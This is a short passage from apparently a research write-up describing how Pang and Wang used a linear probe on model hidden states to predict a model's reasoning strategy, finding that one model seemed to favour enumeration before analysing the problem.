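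Pang and Wang trained a linear classifier, or probe, on hidden states from their string-function models to predict the model's strategy rather than its success. In the model that often fell back on enumeration, the probe predicted the strategy significantly better than chance at the start of the reasoning, before the model had analyzed the function. In the model trained on the mixed problems, it did so only after that analysis. The first model seems to have favored a strategy before working out what the problem required. If so, the probability of its first step would partly reflect a habit from training.
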